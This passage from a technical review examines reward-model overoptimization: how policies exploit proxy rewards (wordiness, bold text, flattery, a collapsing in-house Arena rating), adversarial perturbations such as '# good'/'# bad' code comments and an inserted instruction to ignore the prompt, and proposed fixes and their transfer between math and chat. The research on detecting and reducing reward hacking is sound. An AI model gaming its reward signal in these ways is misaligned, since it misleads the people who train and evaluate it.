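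The same paper asks how much overoptimization a given accuracy should lead one to expect. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The share of any gain in reward that is real is then the variance of true quality divided by the total variance. Wen and colleagues worked out the relationship between this share and pairwise accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

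real share = cos²(π(1 − accuracy))

If a reward model were 75% accurate, half of the gain in its reward would be a gain in true quality. At 90% accuracy, about nine-tenths would be. In this idealized case, accuracy alone determines the amount of overoptimization, and true quality never falls.

The experiments didn't follow the curve. Proxies with similar accuracy achieved quite different shares of the gain. Quality hardly declined as n increased in best-of-n sampling with one gold standard, but it declined noticeably for nearly every proxy with another, which was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped. Something other than random noise affected the results, such as errors that grow in unusual answers, and pairwise accuracy didn't reveal it. The MATH scores in Preference Proxy Evaluations are also pairwise accuracies, so they don't reveal it either.

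### Online training since 2024

A proper follow-up to the Arena experiment would use online training, in which the policy generates new answers and the reward model scores them throughout training, and would again use human votes to evaluate the trained models. No published study appears to have done this with a range of reward models.

The closest test of this link comes from the PPO runs for RewardBench 2, because Malik and colleagues also list the reward models' scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations. Among the nine decent reward models of the same lineage as the policy, results after PPO correlate at −0.44 with scores on that benchmark's checkable half and at 0.12 with scores on the half based on votes. Neither correlation is significant. The PPO results hardly differed between models, and they come from automated tests rather than users.

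*Personalized RewardBench* compared reward models' benchmark rankings with results after PPO and found rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37 for three benchmarks of personal preference. The published values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. With a sample that small, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) is a smaller study in which people and an AI judge evaluated several models, including 3-billion-parameter policies trained online with different rewards. The people and the AI judge mostly agreed, but people gave lower scores to the policy trained on a conventional reward model because its answers were too wordy. Neither an automated chat evaluation nor a math test that doesn't account for length would have detected this.

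The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a clearer case of exploitation. The developers trained a chat model online against a reward model that compares pairs of answers, and tracked the chat model's rating on an in-house version of the Arena. With the first recipe, the rating peaked early and then collapsed as the chat model exploited the reward model. With the second, the rating levelled off early. With the final recipe, which subtracted a penalty for long answers, it kept improving to the end. The in-house rating predicted a 56.5% win rate for the finished model against a rival, GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred the finished model in 56.3% of comparisons.

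One round of DPO can't show that early peak. If Frick and colleagues had trained online and stopped at the right moment, the first Beam recipe might have looked like a success. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) collects ratings from both a proxy judge and a gold judge every 10 steps for about 460 steps, which is a better schedule for catching a decline after an early peak.

The Arena experiment could use a scaled-down version of this. Saving each of the nine policies at three points during online training would give 27 chatbots. At the 2024 rate of about 2,000 comparisons per model, ranking them would take about 27,000 votes, a little over twice as many as before. Since the reward models' math curves already exist, the votes would show whether the reward models that hold up longest in math also do so in chat.

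## Whether fixes and training carry over between settings

The evidence on whether a fix that works in math also works in chat is indirect. Two fixes from 2025 were tested in both settings, but the math and code results come from preset pairs of answers.

### Changes that keep the meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, so a robust reward model should keep choosing the same answer. Some changes are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases. A third group is specific to particular subjects. For code, one change adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

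One of the math changes exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In all of its math pairs, the correct solution puts the final result in a typeset box, and the wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. When the team swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. A reward model that relied on format alone would have fallen to 0%, so this one's scores also depended on the solutions' content. If both solutions used the same format, its accuracy would probably lie between the two figures. The same math pairs also have the length gap that Kim and colleagues found.

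The changes also altered the ranking of the reward models. Among seven conventional models, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. In many cases, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

### A penalty for inconsistent scores

Wu and colleagues' fix trains a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If r is the score, s the answer's rating in the training data, y the answer and ỹ the paraphrase, the loss is

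(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

The main experiments used α = 10. Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, and the reward model scores the answer 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5. The term for the rating error is 0.25 and the term for the gap between the two scores is 10, so training mostly reduces the gap.

The training data, HelpSteer2, focuses on open-ended conversation. RewardBench's reasoning subset is math and code, so it tests whether a fix learned in chat carries over to checkable tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes, averaged over the changes that apply to each subset.

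| RewardBench subset | Ordinary reward model: original → changed, % | With the penalty: original → changed, % | Drop, ordinary → with the penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

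The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the changed ones in both chat subsets, and cut it by about a quarter in math and code. But the drop can also shrink because a reward model does worse on the original pairs. This accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction on Chat Hard, where accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the original pairs and rose by 3.6 on the changed ones.

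Wu and colleagues think accuracy on the changed pairs is the better measure of quality, because reward models may have overfitted to the originals. The penalty raised that accuracy by 4.3 points on Chat, 3.6 on Chat Hard and 3.2 on math and code, but lowered it by 2.2 on Safety. A fix learned entirely from conversations thus helped almost as much in math and code as in chat. This is good evidence for the method claim, although it shows transfer from chat to math and code, and developers usually hope for the reverse.

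Puzzlingly, the penalty helped with paraphrases on Chat but not on math and code. Paraphrasing lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 5.0 points on Chat and 4.9 on math and code. With the penalty, the drop shrank to 1.4 on Chat but grew slightly, to 5.5, on math and code. So the improvement in math and code came entirely from other changes, which the reward model had never seen in training. One possible reason is that paraphrasing a proof or a program is more likely to damage it than paraphrasing advice. The team acknowledges it could not guarantee that its automatic paraphrases kept the meaning.

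A stronger penalty also gave more protection against at least one very different change. Putting the better answer in front of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. With α = 10, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with α = 20, from 80.2% to 72.0%.

To test whether the penalty improves a policy's answers, the team used best-of-64 sampling and also fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. The reward model with the penalty led to better answers in every setting, and these won up to 59% of comparisons with answers from the ordinary reward model. Some of the prompts came from RewardBench, which includes math and code, but language models judged all the answers and no program checked them. One of the two judges had also generated the training paraphrases, though the other judge agreed with it. The team tested only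 best-of-64, so the results can't show whether the penalty delays the point where quality starts to fall as the number of samples grows.

### Keeping scores centered on zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a simpler fix called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. The usual training loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so nothing stops all the scores from drifting upward or downward together. The fix adds a penalty:

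loss = usual loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

If a batch has two comparisons, one with scores of 5 and 3 and the other with scores of 4 and 2, the average score is 3.5, so the penalty is 12.25λ. Subtracting 3.5 from every score removes the penalty without changing any predicted preference.

It isn't obvious why the penalty should make a reward model more robust. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary training widens the gaps between scores mainly by enlarging the activations that the reward model turns into a score, and that the size of these activations then varies a lot, especially on unfamiliar answers. With the penalty, it varied much less. They say the penalty restrains extreme scores, but as written it restrains only the average score, so a batch with scores of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty. Their explanation is therefore incomplete, even if the method works.

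The researchers use "over-optimization" for a reward model that keeps improving on familiar data while its accuracy elsewhere stalls or falls, which is closer to what is usually called overfitting. They tested four scenarios:

- familiar prompts, with answers from the language models that wrote the training answers
- new prompts, with answers from those same models
- familiar prompts, with answers from new models
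- new prompts, with answers from new models

Unfamiliar answers reduced agreement with the gold standard more than unfamiliar prompts did. On new prompts, the ordinary reward model's ranking of answers had a correlation of 0.705 with the gold standard's, which fell to 0.587 when the answers also came from new models. Reward models with the penalty agreed best with the gold standard in all four scenarios.

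The team then used reinforcement learning to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score stopped improving halfway through training, while with the penalty it kept rising. The gold scores in these experiments came from ArmoRM, which Zhang and colleagues had found to favor bold text strongly, so a policy that learned to overuse bold text might well have kept raising its gold score.

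A further experiment used larger reward models and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2:

| Policy | Average answer length | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59 |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41 |
| Trained with the penalized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02 |

Hong and colleagues summarize this as answers 40% shorter and a 7% gain in win rate. The 40% is relative to the policy before training, and the 7% is the relative difference between win rates of 8.41% and 9.02%, a gap of 0.61 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The change in length is far too large to be chance, but the penalty may not be the only cause, because the ordinary reward model was a version its own developers had published and the two reward models may also differ in other details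 of training.

The only results on checkable tasks are accuracies on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one in hard comparisons and plainer in easy ones.

| Penalty weight λ | Chat, % | Math, % | Code, % | Easy, % | Normal, % | Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 69.2 | 62.1 | 53.4 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 |
| 0.0001 | 70.0 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 |
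| 0.001 (used in training) | 70.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 |
| 0.01 | 70.0 | 60.1 | 53.1 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 |

With the largest weight, hard accuracy rose by 7.9 points, but easy accuracy fell by 6.5 and normal accuracy by 1.5. The reward model favored elaborate answers less than before but was no better at finding errors. This weaker preference would also explain the shorter chat answers.

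The averages for math and code show no benefit, but there could still be one, because a weaker preference for elaborate answers raises hard accuracy and lowers easy accuracy, which can leave a subject's average unchanged. The easy and hard scores in the table combine all the subjects, so they don't show whether the bias shrank in math as well as in chat.

*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that handle both images and text, tried a similar penalty but left it out of its standard recipe, so the fix may not work everywhere.

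Neither Wu and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues checked whether their fix delays overoptimization in math or code. This would be fairly easy to check, because Hong and colleagues have released their code and models. Someone could rerun Kim and colleagues' reranking test with and without the penalty and compare the two accuracy curves.

### When a fix needs retuning

A fix can work in two subjects but need to be tuned differently for each. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubrics but ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion earned reward every time. This raised a stronger judge's scores late in training in both medicine and science. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, ignoring about half of the criteria worked better in medicine, and about 30% in science. Both subjects are open-ended, so the experiment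 doesn't show whether the method would help in math.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, reached a similar conclusion about detecting exploitation. They compared language model training with other reinforcement learning environments, where a policy might, for example, exploit a bug in simulated physics. Tracking the correlation between reward and true quality worked in both without modification, but tests that deliberately alter an answer or a behavior had to be designed for each domain. If the same is true of math and chat, a monitoring method may carry over more easily than a specific set of test cases.

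### Reward models that reason before they judge

Another approach is to train the reward model itself on checkable answers. A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts much as they would reward a policy for correct math answers.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, 5,000 from MATH and 17,000 from chat. The worse answer in each math pair had the wrong final result, and the worse answer in each chat pair responded to an altered version of the user's request, much like the wrong answers in RewardBench 2's Focus subset. A judge earned reward only if it picked the better answer in both orders of presentation.

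The table gives the judges' accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations before and after this training. It also includes DeepSeek-GRM, a reasoning reward model that writes its own principles for each request before judging the answers (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025).

| Judge | MATH, % | MBPP-Plus (code), % | Agreement with human votes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained as a judge | 62.9 | 50.1 | 56.4 |
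| J1 8B | 70.0 | 53.1 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained as a judge | 73.1 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| J1 70B | 86.0 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, one judgment | 68.8 | 50.1 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, vote over 32 judgments | 70.0 | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B, conventional | 73.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

Training improved J1 70B, the 70-billion-parameter judge, by 12.9 points on MATH but raised its agreement with human votes by only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The smaller judge gained 7.1 points on MATH and 3.9 on human votes. The larger judge's small gain on human votes may be partly because voters disagree with one another, which leaves a strong judge little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, agreed with 68.0% of the votes, only 1.7 points more than J1 70B.

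The chat pairs may also have been poor training for predicting votes, because they trained the judge to notice when an answer misses the request, while Arena users usually choose between two answers that both address it. Each judge trained on math and chat pairs together, so the scores don't isolate how much of the smaller judge's gain on votes came from math.

Sampling more judgments from DeepSeek-GRM had the opposite effect, adding 2.5 points on votes and 1.2 on MATH. Even with 32 judgments, it scored lower than DeepSeek's conventional reward model of the same size in all three columns. Writing out reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee better judgment, even in math.

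*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares more closely how training in reasoning affects the two kinds of judgment. Its reward models first classify each request as chat or reasoning. For chat, they write a rubric and compare the answers against it, while for reasoning they solve the problem first and then check the answers against their solution.

The team built two versions of the reward model at each size. One started from an ordinary instruction-following model and learned to judge from 8,700 examples written by stronger models. The other started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples, many of them long chains of reasoning. The team then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on preference data from chat, math and code.

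| Size | RM-Bench: ordinary start, % | RM-Bench: reasoning start, % | RMB: ordinary start, % | RMB: reasoning start, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.2 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| 14B | 76.1 | 81.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| 32B | 79.1 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 69.8 |

At every model size, the reasoning start raised the score on RM-Bench and lowered it on RMB's user requests. Within RM-Bench, it raised math accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter models from 80.2% to 91.8% but lowered chat accuracy from 75.3% to 74.2%. The smaller models showed the same pattern.

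The comparison shows that a reward model can get much better at judging math without getting any better at judging chat. The 32-billion-parameter version with the higher math score was slightly worse on both chat measures. This doesn't prove that training in reasoning harms judgment in chat, because the two starting points differ in more than their exposure to math.

These scores come from fixed pairs, not from policies trained against the judges. A judge that solves the problem first should be harder to fool with a confident wrong solution, because it can compare that solution with its own result. When it judges a wedding toast, it has only the rubric it just wrote, which may omit something important, as the rubrics in the Scale AI study did. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It notes that reasoning reward models remain little explored there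 and warns that giving each step a single number leaves room for reward hacking.

### Training a policy in one setting and testing it in the other

Yin and colleagues tested whether the policy's own skills carry over between settings. Besides the runs on math problems and web questions, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 chat prompts, with the same PPO settings and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. For the web questions, a small language model checked the policy's answers against reference answers.

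| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500, % | AIME, % | HumanEval (code), % | AlpacaEval 2, % | Arena-Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checking model | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
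| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A policy trained on chat with a reward model scored 79.2% on MATH500, nearly matching the 79.8% of a policy trained on math with a checker, although the reward model had no access to reference answers. The math-trained policy had a larger lead on AIME's harder competition problems. Math training carried over much less to chat, where the math-trained policy won 29.9% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, compared with 61.2% for the chat-trained policy.

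These results measure how a policy's skill transfers, so they are only indirect evidence about the robustness of reward models. The checker graded the policy's math, whereas the reward model had scored its answers to chat prompts. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model in chat, for instance by flattering users, its accuracy on MATH500 might not have changed.

The math gain also doesn't prove that the reward model is good at recognizing correct answers. Yin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that its preferences may partly reflect correctness. But the base model may also have had mathematical ability that almost any sensible reinforcement learning would bring out. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4%, more than half of the gain from training on 5,000. The share of problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the improvement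 wasn't only in formatting. A run with random rewards would help separate the two explanations.

The chat-trained policy did better than the math-trained policy in these chat tests, but the size of its advantage is less certain. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers as the main judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 61.2% to 21.9% for the chat-trained policy and from 29.9% to 8.9% for the math-trained policy. The chat-trained policy also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard, by 77.0% to 62.8%, after an adjustment for length and formatting. The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter policy. None of these checks used human judges, who might have noticed exploitation that both language models missed.

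The order of training mattered too. A policy trained on math with a checker and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Reversing the order gave 80.4% and 52.2%, with the later math training lowering the chat-trained policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points. Both orders scored about 80% on Arena-Hard. Chat results after training in both settings therefore depend on the order of training as well as on the reward model.

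In one part of the study, Yin and colleagues compared reward models by repeating the chat run with two smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on the same preference data. The table adds each reward model's math score on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model used for chat training | Its RewardBench 2 math score, % | Policy's MATH500, % | Policy's AlpacaEval 2, % | Policy's Arena-Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
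| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.4 | 78.6 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 80.0 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The reward model with the best math score produced the best policy on AlpacaEval 2 and the worst on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard differences are small enough to be due to chance, and three closely related reward models aren't enough to settle the ranking claim. A developer who chose among them by math score would have gained 7 or 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1 or 2 on Arena-Hard.
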